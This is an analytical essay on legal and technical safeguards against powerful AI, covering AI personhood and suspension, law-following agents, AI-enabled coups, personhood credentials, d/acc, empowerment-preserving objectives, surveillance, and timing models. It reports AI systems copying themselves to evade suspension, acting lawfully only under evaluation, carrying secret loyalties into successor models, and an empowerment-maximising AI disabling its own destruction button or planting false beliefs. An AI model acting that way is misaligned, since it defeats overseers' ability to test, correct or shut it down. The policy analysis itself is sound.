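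Suspending an AI has parallels in human law. A health authority can quarantine a traveller who has done nothing wrong, and a judge can hold a dangerous defendant before trial. In an emergency, American officials can often act first and hold the hearing afterwards. Suspension is milder than any of these in one respect, because a suspended AI need not experience the wait, whereas a prisoner loses years of life.

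The argument is persuasive about what the law could permit, but practice could differ. An AI with lawyers could ask a court to delay its suspension, and even one day is a long delay for a system that can copy itself in minutes. Suspending one copy does not stop another that is running in a different country. A stored system also remains a risk because anyone who takes over the storage can restart it, and a suspension with no end date starts to look like deletion. If another AI conducts the review, people must be able to trust that AI. Apart from the court delay, these problems also affect an off-switch for AIs without rights, so rights may add only modest legal obstacles if the statute clearly places suspension before the hearing.

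Alexander and Simon take no position on whether anyone should build such systems and describe their work as a plan B in case a ban fails.

### Are bans on personhood premature?

Several American states have already passed preventive laws on the legal status of AI. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* argues that these laws are premature, because legislators can't settle by vote whether a machine is conscious, and declaring that it isn't commits the state to a scientific claim that may turn out to be false. The essay identifies possible costs and benefits of legal personhood and advises lawmakers to avoid any lasting decision for now.

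There are specific reasons for this objection beyond a general preference for waiting. A broad ban would rule out the private-law package, which might reduce the risk of conflict, before anyone had tried it on a small scale. Bans can also extend beyond AI. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) shows that the Idaho and Utah statutes cover animals and nature as well. And if some AI systems turned out to have interests of their own, the ban would harm them and they could not vote to repeal it, while people who profit from owning them would have a strong incentive to keep it.

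Supporters of bans can answer that if legislatures do nothing, the decision passes to the first court that hears a well-prepared case, or to the first state that charters a company with no humans in it. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, observes that law develops by analogy, and that someone could build a plausible argument for AI personhood on the rights of business corporations. A company formed in one American state can usually do business in the others, so one permissive state could settle much of the matter for all of them.

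Wrongly granting rights is also harder to correct than wrongly denying them. A legislature can repeal an ordinary ban by majority vote, and AIs can start to acquire rights the next day. Withdrawing rights means taking property and contracts away from entities that by then have money, lawyers and human business partners who depend on them. This favours starting with denial, even for someone who thinks Salib and Goldstein will eventually be proved right. The case for denial is weaker if owners of AI become powerful enough to block repeal, or if a state writes the ban into its constitution.

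A ban on legal personhood for AI systems need not include a declaration about consciousness, which would add nothing to the ban's effect on liability or control. A statute could say that no AI system is a legal person, keep a human or a properly funded company answerable for each one, and require the legislature to review the question after a fixed number of years. This would prevent AI systems from gaining legal status through the courts or through empty companies. A later legislature could still try private-law rights on a few systems, with compulsory insurance and a suspension rule from the first day.

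## Legal and technical limits on what AI agents can do to people

A law that keeps a human or a funded company answerable for every AI agent settles who pays after an agent does harm. It does less to prevent the harm, and it is weakest when the agent works for a government, because governments are often immune from lawsuits. The five proposals below are meant to prevent harm by limiting what agents, or the people who command them, can do.

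### Duties without rights

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, should refuse to break the law even when their principal (the person or body they work for) orders it, but otherwise stay loyal. They use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that breaks the law whenever doing so serves its principal.

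O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law can impose duties on AI agents even though they are not legal persons, because an entity can have duties without having rights. They would make the agent a "legal actor", meaning that the law would attribute some actions to the agent itself and impose duties on it. The agent could not own property or sue. The law already protects small children, comatose patients and some rivers without imposing duties on them, so it already separates rights from duties. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that we should blame the stabber and not the knife. But if a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, they think it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

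Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds an existing legal model in Spain, whose law recognises entities without legal personality. For example, an inheritance that no heir has yet accepted can owe tax there. The legal side of the proposal therefore looks feasible. Many crimes require intent, which software may not have, but O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could infer it from outward evidence, as they already do with people.

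The closest precedent for duties without any rights is slavery. O'Keefe and colleagues raise this themselves, and they doubt that a society could indefinitely withhold rights from agents that had become important to its economy and its courts. Their proposal does not depend on settling the question of standing, but that question would probably arise again.

### The official who refuses

The soldiers and clerks needed for a coup may refuse illegal orders partly out of conscience and partly because they could be imprisoned or sued. An AI henchman has nothing of its own to lose, so it has reason to obey the law only when getting caught would hurt its principal. It will therefore break the law whenever it expects to get away with it.

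The same problem arises in cases much smaller than a coup. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a prisoner who needs a daily medicine for a month to save his eyesight. He insults a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note that stops the medicine. Today the prisoner can sue the warden personally under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will usually cover the damages. Now suppose an AI agent runs the prison and forges the note. The prisoner's eyesight is damaged, and he has nobody to sue. The statute applies only to "persons", so he can't sue the agent. He has no claim against the medical staff because they believed the note, and in this example the state itself is immune.

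Making a named official answerable for the agent would close this gap, but only after the damage was done. O'Keefe and colleagues want testing before deployment, to keep agents that don't reliably follow the law out of sensitive government roles. They also suggest letting courts set aside an AI henchman's official orders, and building chips that run only certified agents.

This would mainly obstruct a small group that wants to use AI to seize power. If the training works, it would also limit an agent that might seize power itself. It would do little about gradual disempowerment, since every step may be legal.

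The main weakness is technical, because nobody knows how to make an advanced AI system reliably follow any set of rules, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge. Hernandez Delgado worries that agents will behave lawfully under evaluation and break the law once oversight weakens. A test score can't rule this out, because the test is itself a form of oversight. Even supporters of the proposal, such as O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, cautiously call law-following agents a "plausibly desirable" form of technology.

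How much the rule restricts liberty depends on whether it applies to government or private agents. A government has no civil liberties, so testing its agents does citizens little harm beyond slowing services. But O'Keefe and colleagues warn that requiring private developers to get approval for every agent could seriously restrict personal liberty if the approval system is badly designed. They are undecided about what to require of private actors, though their proposals for government are much firmer. They also think privacy could improve, because police who can trust privately owned agents to obey the law have less reason to search or monitor the owners.

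### When the law is unjust, or AI systems help write it

O'Keefe and colleagues would rather have AI agents follow the law than values chosen by an AI company, because in a republic elected representatives make the law and courts interpret it. The strength of that argument depends on how good the government is. If a regime has made persecution legal, a law-following agent has no legal ground to refuse to take part, whereas a human clerk might obstruct it by deliberately losing a file.

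Democracies pass unjust laws too. In 1956 a grand jury in Montgomery, Alabama indicted dozens of leaders of the bus boycott against racial segregation, including Martin Luther King, under a state law against boycotts. An AI agent required to obey the law might have had to refuse to organise the boycott's car pools. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that such agents should probably not obey every law in every case, partly because legal systems need some disobedience to develop. But then whoever chooses which laws an agent may break gains a good deal of power.

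Law-following agents also give power to whoever interprets the law. An agent could predict how a court would rule, but many rules that bind a president never reach a court. The president can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether an agent could lawfully ignore one. They also worry that a single district judge could change how every law-following agent behaves. When thousands of human officials read a bad ruling, some resist it or read it narrowly, which gives higher courts time to correct it, whereas identical agents might all change their behavior at once.

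These difficulties grow if AI systems help make the law. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes three roles for highly capable agents. They become subjects of law in practice, because their actions either comply with it or violate it. They become consumers of law when they sign contracts or go to court, and producers and enforcers of law when they write, interpret and administer it. Kolt points out that AI systems can already draft legislation and write opinions that resemble a judge's.

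An agent could therefore follow the law and still escape its limits if agents had helped write them. This could happen without any agent planning it. Suppose a legislature uses AI systems to draft a 2,000-page bill, and one definition on page 1,400 exempts automated decisions from a right of appeal. If other AI systems summarise the bill for legislators and omit the definition, the exemption becomes law without any human having chosen it. Kolt expects legal doctrine to become more centralised, more brittle and easier for AI agents to reshape. He hopes for a "coevolution" in which humans and agents change the law together and human autonomy survives. This remains only a hope, because the idea does not cover what happens when the two disagree. A partial safeguard would be to require people to write, and read in full, any law that governs AI agents.

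### Rules against AI-enabled coups

Law-following training fails if someone at the developer secretly removes it. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar address this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought, and identify three risk factors. The first is an AI workforce loyal to one leader. The second is a secret loyalty in a system that appears to serve everyone. If AI systems build their own successors, one compromised model could pass this loyalty to later models, including those that armies buy. The third is exclusive access, where a few people have AI for strategy, hacking or weapons design that nobody else can match.

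Their recommendations correspond roughly to these factors:

| Risk factor | What developers would do | What governments would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to one leader | Train models to refuse to help with coups, and write this into government contracts | Ban partisan use of government AI, and let no single person command enough military AI to seize power |
| Secret loyalties | Let independent teams audit models, and secure the training process against insiders | Require such audits, and buy military AI from several suppliers |
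| Exclusive access | Disclose what models can do and how computing power is used, and give several independent bodies access | Build expertise in the legislature as well as the executive, and avoid one central AI project unless other risks require it |

The measures are meant to make a coup depend on many people's cooperation again. They should also make it somewhat harder for a misaligned AI to take over, because a small group that seizes power with AI has to trust its AI systems with weapons and has few people left to check those systems.

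Agreement on these rules is difficult because the heads of government and of AI companies who would have to adopt them are the people they restrain. The best time to get agreement is before anyone knows who will lead, when each contender has reason to fear a rival's coup. Once one company or faction is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to accept limits.

The rules could also harm liberty in two ways. An auditor checking whether a model is helping to plan a coup needs records of what people ask it, and those records would also reveal a lot of lawful political activity. And a model that refuses to help overthrow a government may also refuse to help citizens resist one that has cancelled elections. To tell a coup from resistance to one, the model has to determine which side is legitimate, and a usurper who controls the courts and the official records has a good chance of misleading it.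 The rules in the table that do less harm to liberty restrict only a few powerful people. Splitting command over military AI, for example, takes no freedom from ordinary citizens.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

If an AI agent can open 50,000 accounts overnight, officials reading comments on a proposed law can no longer tell how many people object. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that proves its holder is a real person and reveals nothing else about them. The proposal requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to link the person's activity across services, even if the services and the issuer compare records.

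One standard way to build this goes as follows:

1. Mara visits an issuer, such as a city office, and shows her passport. The clerk checks that she has not enrolled before.
2. Her phone creates a long secret number and keeps it. It sends the office a scrambled version, from which nobody can work out the secret, and the office adds this version to a public list.
3. Mara opens an account on a forum. Her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that convinces the forum that her secret matches some entry on the list without revealing which one.
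4. Her phone also combines the secret with the forum's name to produce a pseudonym. If she tries to open a second account there, the same pseudonym comes out and the forum can refuse. On any other site the pseudonym is different, so the two sites can't tell that she is the same person.

This protects public debate, so it helps mainly against gradual disempowerment in culture and politics. It also makes it harder for a small group to fake a popular movement, but it offers no protection against force.

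A credential shows that a person enrolled but not who is typing now. Its holder can let an AI agent use the account, or rent the credential to a company that runs thousands of agents. Buying 50,000 credentials from 50,000 people is still far more expensive than creating 50,000 free accounts, so a credential system would reduce mass fakery without ending it.

Exclusion is a larger problem. The World Bank has estimated that around 850 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have papers but no smartphone. If banks, job sites and forums all ask for a credential, these people lose access to much of ordinary life. Bans also become harder to evade. A person banned from a forum today can return under a new name, but under this system the new account would have the same pseudonym. This would help keep stalkers out, but it would also make it harder for dissidents to return to a dominant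 platform that had banned them.

A government that issues credentials could deny them to its opponents. It could also issue a million to people who do not exist and use them to run its own agents, and the anonymity that protects Mara would help hide the fraud. Adler and colleagues therefore favour having several issuers, both governmental and private. This gives each issuer less power, though a person who enrols with five issuers can then open five accounts on any site that accepts all of them. That seems a minor drawback compared with having a single office decide who may speak. It would be equally important to limit where services may demand a credential, for example to petitions and public consultations, and not to allow the demand for ordinary reading and writing.

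### Protection without a central authority

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain platform Ethereum, tries to avoid gatekeepers altogether. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues for "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, where the "d" can also stand for decentralised or democratic. He wants to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, as mountains have done for Switzerland, and prefers those that don't require anyone to control everyone else.

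Clean indoor air, for example, can stop an epidemic without anyone having to track the sick, confine them or check their papers. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, and better ventilation and filters prevent 70 percent of infections, each infects only 0.9 others and the epidemic dies out. Buterin also includes software whose security programmers can prove mathematically, and Community Notes, a system on the social network X that shows users' corrections to a post only when people who usually disagree find them helpful.

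Defences like these help regardless of who is attacking. Securing a power grid makes it harder for a rogue AI, a foreign army or a domestic faction planning a coup to disable it. These defences help less with gradual disempowerment, since measures such as cleaning the air don't give people wages or political influence.

Protecting people with defensive technology works only where defence is feasible. In some fields attackers may keep the advantage, because they need only one gap while defenders have to close them all. Defensive tools can also be used to attack. Software that finds security holes, for example, helps people exploit them as much as it helps people fix them. Some defences, such as clean air, benefit people who didn't pay for them, so markets supply too little. The usual remedy is public money, which involves the state again.

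Buterin's follow-up, *d/acc: One year later* (2025), accepts that AI may advance too fast for defences to be ready in time. He proposes legal liability first and, if that is not enough, the ability to impose a "soft pause" that would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Large AI chips would keep running only if they received new signatures each week from three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could shut down a rival's machines and keep their own running.

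This is a limited form of central control. The three bodies would not learn what anyone was computing and could not choose whom to stop, but any one of them could withhold its signature and pause everyone, including hospitals and newspapers that rely on large models. Of the five proposals, d/acc in its original form restricts liberty least. The soft pause adds a real restriction but gives some protection if the defences come too late.

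### A system whose goal is to preserve human power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, ask what would happen if an AI system's main goal were to preserve people's power. The other proposals add limits around the system's main goal without changing it.

In AI research, "empowerment" usually has a technical meaning that Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005: how much a person's choice of action determines what happens next, measured in bits. Someone with eight buttons that reliably produce eight different results has three bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Someone whose buttons do nothing has zero. Heitzig and Potham object that this measure doesn't ask whether people can attain goals. It also ignores the mistakes people make. For each person *h* and each possible goal *g*, they estimate *C*, roughly the chance that the person would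 attain the goal if they wanted it, reduced a little for delay. The person's power is then

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h(g)^{\zeta}$$

where ζ (zeta) is greater than 1, so that reliable goals count for more. They suggest a value of 2. Four goals that each succeed half the time then add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1, the same as a single certain goal. A person who can choose among *k* certain goals has log₂ *k* bits.

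The second formula combines everyone's power:

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_{h} 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

The number ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula protects the weakest. If ξ is 1 and all goals are certain, the formula divides one by each person's number of goals, adds the results, and takes the negative base-2 logarithm of the sum. Suppose Ana can attain 8 goals and Ben only 2.

| What the AI does | Ana's goals | Ben's goals | Combined power *P* |
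|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 2 | 0.68 |
| Doubles Ana's options | 16 | 2 | 0.83 |
| Doubles Ben's options | 8 | 4 | 1.42 |
| Gives Ana a million and leaves Ben one | 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.00 |

The AI does far better by helping Ben, and no gain to Ana can make up for taking away Ben's last choice. Heitzig and Potham prove a general version of this. If everyone starts with one bit, no gain to up to 2^ξ − 1 other people can justify taking one person's bit. With ξ at 3, this protects one person against the interests of seven others. Protecting one person against the rest of humanity would require a ξ of about 33. At that extreme setting, almost any threat to one person's last choice could block projects that help billions.

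The last formula extends this over time:

$$L = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{u \ge t} \gamma^{\,u-t}\, 2^{-\eta P_u}\right)^{\rho}\right]$$

The measure *L* adds up combined power at every future moment *u*, discounts later moments by γ, gives extra weight to bad periods through η and penalises uncertainty through ρ. The AI tends to choose actions that raise *L* but does not always take the highest-scoring one, because *L* will miss some kinds of power and maximising *L* could destroy them.

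The mathematics can lead the AI to confirm an order before obeying it. In one example, a person makes a mistake 10 percent of the time when giving or confirming an order. If the AI obeys at once, the person's capability to get what they want is 0.89. One request for confirmation raises it to 0.96, and a second lowers it very slightly, so the AI asks once and then obeys. The system also doesn't need to know what a particular person wants, only what people could want, which gives it a privacy advantage over assistants that learn by studying their users.

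Other results are worse for liberty. Heitzig and Potham find that the AI would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroys it, because losing it permanently would leave them with fewer options. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them coordinate, or gain more power than it gives them, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand. In each case the AI decides what is good for human power and people can't overrule it, which is domination by Pettit's test even if everyone's score goes up. Heitzig and Potham mention using the measure as a constraint on some other goal instead, which seems better for liberty, provided that people can still switch the system off for good.

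This is the only one of the five proposals that directly opposes gradual disempowerment, because the AI would treat each loss of human options as a harm. It is also the furthest from practical use. Heitzig and Potham prove results for small, idealised cases and leave experiments to a companion paper. The AI would need an accurate model of how people behave, and they warn that training could produce a convenient but false one that overstates people's power. A would-be dictator could also still choose to build an obedient AI instead of one with this goal.

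### Protection that depends on surveillance

Most of these proposals require some monitoring, such as testing agents, auditing their use or keeping a list of credential holders. Nick Bostrom makes the strongest case for extensive monitoring in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. In his best-known example, "easy nukes", he supposes that physics had allowed anyone to make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people, a few would have used it, and no ordinary police force could have stopped them all.

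Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make such devastation extremely likely, unless the world gains much stronger preventive policing and global governance. To show what the policing might involve, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. AI would screen the recordings and alert human officers to anything suspicious. Bostrom doesn't recommend building this now. He says it could entrench a tyranny, and that although his hypothesis gives a reason for such measures, other reasons may outweigh it.

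Even a very accurate system would harm many innocent people. Suppose 1,000 people out of 8 billion are planning mass murder, and the screening catches all of them while wrongly flagging one innocent person in 10,000 each year. Officers would investigate about 800,000 innocent people to find 1,000 guilty ones. Many people would accept that if an easily made nuclear weapon existed, but otherwise they would gain very little from building the tool a dictator most wants.

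The economist Bryan Caplan gave a civil-libertarian answer in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited. In a passage quoted by O'Keefe and colleagues, he says the safest way to avoid totalitarianism is "freedom for individuals combined with heavy scrutiny for government". He argues that private use of new technology helps people pursue many different ends, while government use risks a slide towards total control. Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) similarly argues that limiting powerful AI models to a few approved companies and agencies would concentrate the power that the limits were supposed to contain.

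Caplan's advice to scrutinise the government works well against coups but does nothing to stop someone from building an easily made nuclear weapon in his garage. Bostrom's policing addresses that danger but works badly against coups. Which danger is larger is partly an empirical question. Nobody has yet invented a technology as dangerous as the one Bostrom imagines, while many governments have used surveillance against their critics. This favours Caplan's approach as the default, with exceptions for plainly catastrophic materials and capabilities, such as the ingredients of a biological weapon.

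Monitoring AI agents instead of people does not fully avoid the conflict, because an agent's log can also reveal what its user does. If an agent answers someone's email, books their doctor's appointments and manages their money, its log is close to a diary of that person's life. A rule that let regulators read every agent's log would allow almost as much surveillance as Bostrom's collar, without anyone having to wear one. The log could instead stay encrypted under the user's control, so that regulators would need a court order to open it. Agents that work for the government could keep logs that independent inspectors can read at any time.

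## When to act: decision models and the costs of acting early

A rule about who may read an AI agent's logs imposes burdens from the day it takes effect, but the abuse it guards against may never happen. Most safeguards against powerful digital entities share this problem. Economists studied a version of it in the 1970s, when they asked whether to develop wild land before anyone knew its value.

### The value of keeping a choice open

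*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that the chance to learn more should make people warier of a step they can't undo. An example adapted from the OECD's *Quasi-option value* shows why. A forest may hold very valuable genetic information. Preserving it is worth 320 if it does and 60 if it doesn't. Clearing it is worth 200 today or 140 later.

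Suppose the forest is equally likely to be valuable or ordinary. Preserving it forever is worth 190 on average, so a standard cost-benefit analysis favors clearing it today. But an owner who waits to find out can keep the forest if it is valuable (320) and clear it if it isn't (140). Waiting is therefore worth 230 on average, which is more than clearing the forest now and 40 more than committing to preserve it forever. The extra 40 is the option value of leaving the forest alone today, meaning the value of keeping the choice open until more is known.

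Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form. If *K* is the uncertain later benefit of keeping the land and *D* is the uncertain later benefit of developing it, then

$$\text{option value} = \mathbb{E}[\max(K, D)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[K], \mathbb{E}[D]) \ge 0$$

The first term is what people can expect if they choose after learning the answer, and the second is what they can expect if they choose before. The difference is never negative, because someone who learns the answer is free to ignore it. The result holds even if people don't dislike risk, but it requires that waiting teaches them something and that they can still act on it. If nobody will know more in ten years than they know today, waiting ten years gains nothing.

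Both sides of the debate about AI can use this argument. People who fear handing ministries to AI systems can compare the handover to clearing the forest and argue that governments should wait to automate. Those who worry more about bad regulation can argue that the new law is the permanent step, so legislatures should wait to pass it.

### When the remedy is permanent too

A company that scraps a machine to comply with a rule can't get the machine back if the rule turns out to be pointless. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* therefore compares regulating to an investment that the investor can postpone but can't fully recover.

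*Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) includes both kinds of permanence in one model. In its example, a rule would end emissions of 300,000 tons of a pollutant a year, at an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion. Each ton in the environment now does $20 of damage a year. In ten years that figure will be either $10 or $30, with equal probability. The rule's expected benefit is $2.5 billion, so by a standard analysis it should be adopted at once.

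Waiting ten years saves $1.33 billion in expected costs, mostly because society may never need to spend the $2 billion. It also causes $1.243 billion in expected extra damage, so waiting is better by $87 million. This result assumes that 2 percent of the pollutant disappears each year. If only 1 percent does, the expected extra damage from waiting rises to $1.492 billion, and acting at once is better by $162 million. The right decision changes even though the rule, its cost and the uncertainty about damage per ton stay the same.

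Pindyck also finds that greater uncertainty about the damage can strengthen the case for waiting, even when it makes the worst case worse. If the damage per ton will turn out to be $0 or $40 instead of $10 or $30, waiting is better than acting early by $506 million. Society still adopts the rule after ten years if the damage turns out to be $40. The added uncertainty therefore matters only if the damage turns out to be $0, when society benefits even more from not having paid for the rule.

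That result holds because a late rule against pollution still stops all later emissions, whereas one against a government that has automated its army and courts might stop nothing. The economist Charles Sims notes that in these models, sunk costs and political inflexibility often matter more than permanent environmental damage. He re-examines that finding for damage with a tipping point, the case closest to lock-in.

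Option value can also distract from simpler questions. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as what the forests were worth to the rest of the world. There are few such studies, but this one suggests that for AI, working out how bad each threat would be may be more useful than refining a theory of delay.

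### A worked example

As a made-up example, suppose a threat to liberty has a 5 percent chance of being real and would do 100 units of harm if it is. A protective measure has drawbacks equal to 3 units of harm and, if taken early, prevents 80 percent of the harm from the threat.

Doing nothing has an expected loss of 5 percent of 100, or 5. Acting now has an expected loss of 4, made up of a certain loss of 3 and a 5 percent chance of the remaining 20 units of harm. The third choice is to wait until everyone knows whether the threat is real, and act only if it is. Let *q* be the chance that late action still works as well as early action. If the threat is real, late action adds a loss of 3 and reduces the harm of 100 by 80*q* on average. Waiting therefore has an expected loss of 0.05 × (103 − 80*q*), or 5.15 − 4*q*.

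| | 5% chance that the threat is real | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 20 |
| Act now | 4 | 7 |
| Wait, then act only if the threat is real | 5.15 − 4*q* | 20.6 − 16*q* |
| Waiting beats acting now if *q* exceeds | 0.29 | 0.85 |

If a threat has a 5 percent chance of occurring, waiting is the better choice even if late action will probably fail, but at 20 percent, waiting is better only if late action is very reliable. Two people who agree on how reliable late action is can therefore still disagree about waiting, because they disagree about how likely the threat is.

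*q* is easy to overestimate because three steps must all succeed. Somebody has to recognise the threat in time, a government has to act on the warning, and the measure then has to work against an opponent that may have grown stronger. If each step has a 66 percent chance of success, *q* is only about 0.29, the break-even point for the 5 percent threat. For *q* to reach 0.85, each step would need about a 95 percent chance.

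The example also shows that preparation is a good substitute for early restrictions only while the threat is fairly unlikely. Suppose *q* is 0.2, so that waiting costs 4.35 and acting now is slightly better. If a government spends 0.5 on trained inspectors and a register of agents, and this raises *q* to 0.7, the total cost of preparing and then waiting is 2.85, which is better than either acting now or waiting unprepared. For the 20 percent threat, the same preparation lowers the total cost of waiting to 9.9, but acting now costs only 7.

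The model adds up costs regardless of who bears them. A licensing rule might impose 3 units of cost on software developers and spare a political minority 100, but the total doesn't show whether that is fair. The model also assumes that people know the probabilities, which are in dispute for nearly every threat from AI.

### Early measures that prove mistaken and permanent

So far the only loss from acting on a false threat has been the 3 units spent. Some measures cause a larger loss because nobody can undo them. Suppose a country, fearing swarms of AI agents posing as people, makes everyone use a personhood credential to read or write online. If the swarms never come, officials may still want to keep the system because it has become useful for policing.

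Let *m* be this extra cost, which people bear only if the threat is not real. It adds 0.95*m* to the expected cost of acting now if the threat has a 5 percent chance of being real, and 0.8*m* if the chance is 20 percent.

| Extra cost *m* | Acting now, 5% threat | Waiting wins if *q* exceeds | Acting now, 20% threat | Waiting wins if *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.29 | 7 | 0.85 |
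| 1 | 4.95 | 0.05 | 7.8 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 5.9 | (always wins) | 8.6 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 13.5 | (always wins) | 15 | 0.35 |

An extra cost of just over 1 makes acting now worse than doing nothing against the 5 percent threat, but against the 20 percent threat, *m* must pass 16 before that happens. A small risk of permanent damage to liberty is therefore enough to rule out an early measure against the less likely threat, but not against the more likely one.

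Making a measure easier to undo, by contrast, strengthens the case for acting early. Pindyck considers a case in which reversing a rule recovers part of its cost. In the worked example, suppose a government can recover half of the cost of 3 if the threat turns out not to be real. Acting now against the 5 percent threat then costs only about 2.6, and waiting is better only if *q* exceeds 0.64. An expiry date can therefore strengthen the case for acting early as much as better evidence of the threat can.

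Expiry dates work only if legislators let laws expire. The US Congress set several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, then renewed them repeatedly. A stronger expiry clause would require the government to show that the threat had materialised before renewing the law.

### Knowing early and controlling late

In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied the social control of technology, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, people can steer a technology but don't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). In the worked example, waiting lets people learn whether the threat is real but lowers *q*.

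*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why laboratory research alone can't solve this. A young technology can still change form, and many of its effects appear only once people use it widely and have built their routines around it. Suppose a welfare office replaces 400 caseworkers with an AI system. After two years, the office has enough data to see which claimants the system wrongly rejects, but by then the caseworkers have found other jobs and nobody else knows how to decide a claim.

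Genus and Stirling complain that scholars often cite the dilemma but neglect Collingridge's proposed response. He recommended keeping several technical options open, choosing systems that still work tolerably when people make mistakes, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. The welfare office could buy from two suppliers and keep 50 caseworkers to decide a random share of claims. It would have to pay their salaries every year, and the expense would look wasteful until the system failed.

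The dilemma also doesn't hold in every case. Genus and Stirling point out that people can avoid big mistakes by using what they know about similar decisions, even when they know little about the technology. Nobody needs to know how military AI will develop to see that one person shouldn't command all of it. But it is much harder to say today how a country should count the votes of digital minds.

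### Which kind of work should come first?

The philosopher Toby Ord asked when to work on a threat, rather than when to pass laws about it. His 2014 paper for the Global Priorities Project, *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk*, concerns threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. His main reason for delay is that people are "nearsighted" about time. Someone who spends a decade on a distant threat may find that they chose the wrong threat, took the wrong approach, or did work that others would have done anyway. The same work usually achieves more when the threat is close enough to understand well.

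Ord gives four reasons why some work should still come early. Correcting a wrong course helps more the sooner it is done. Skills and better organisation are useful for longer if they are gained early. Early work can recruit people or raise money, so an hour now might bring a hundred hours later. Some research has to happen in sequence, so extra people at the end can't make up for a late start. As a rough guess, he thinks it plausible that specific research done decades early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work that builds a field or sets its direction could have ten times as much.

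One reader replied that a movement needs actual research to attract researchers, and that people learn things by trying them out that they can't learn by planning. Ord allows for some early research on specific risks, mainly because it shows whether a risk is credible and helps a field grow. For civil liberties, his argument favours training judges and inspectors now rather than drafting detailed election law for copies. But Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, and anyone who expects it sooner has less reason to leave direct work for later.

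Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, builds on that uncertainty. If AI comes late, many people will have time to work on its dangers. If it comes soon, only the people already working can help. Early scenarios may therefore deserve more effort than their probability alone suggests. He assumes that each extra unit of work adds less than the one before, so that an eleventh researcher adds far more to a team of ten than one more adds to a team of a thousand. This gives

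$$\frac{v(S)}{v(L)} = \frac{p(S)}{p(L)} \times \frac{n(S)}{n(L)} \times \frac{r(L)}{r(S)}$$

Here *S* means that roughly human-level AI arrives within 20 years of 2015, and *L* that it arrives 20 to 70 years after 2015. For each scenario, *v* is the value of extra work today, *p* is the scenario's probability, *n* is the relevance of today's work to it, and *r* is the total work it will ever receive. In the median estimates of researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, *S* is 0.22 times as likely as *L*, today's work is 1.5 times as relevant to *S*, and *L* will receive 10 times as much work in total. Multiplying these ratios makes extra work today on *S* about 3.3 times as valuable as extra work on *L*.

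His second model assumes that work done today attracts more work later, so the early scenario has only about two thirds of the value of the late one. He thinks the truth lies between the two models. The estimates are very uncertain. Multiplying the lowest answers in the first model gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. The models are better evidence against ignoring either scenario than for any particular division of effort.

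This reasoning gives some support to the view in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that work on coups is more urgent than work on slow loss of influence. But this holds only if people use the extra time they have to address the slower threat before the institutions they need have weakened.

Resources saved for later can also be lost. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that funders should probably spend more now. It names the FTX Foundation as one of the field's crucial funders, and the cryptocurrency exchange behind that foundation went bankrupt in November 2022.

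### What acting early can cost

Opponents of early rules point to six kinds of cost:

- Wrong target. A rule may address a danger that later takes a different form. A law against AI systems that seize power would do nothing about a company whose obedient AI systems help it buy up a country's media.
- Obsolete rules. Legislators have to define what they regulate. If a statute covers models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, a later method may produce equally capable models with less, and the statute will miss them.
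- Capture by incumbents. Suppose every developer has to pay $2 million a year for audits. That is 0.02 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $10 billion and 20 percent for one with sales of $10 million. Large companies may welcome such a rule, and the concentration that follows can itself threaten liberty.
- Forgone benefits. Strict rules also delay useful systems, including some that protect rights. An AI agent that helps tenants contest evictions is worth most to people who can't pay a lawyer.
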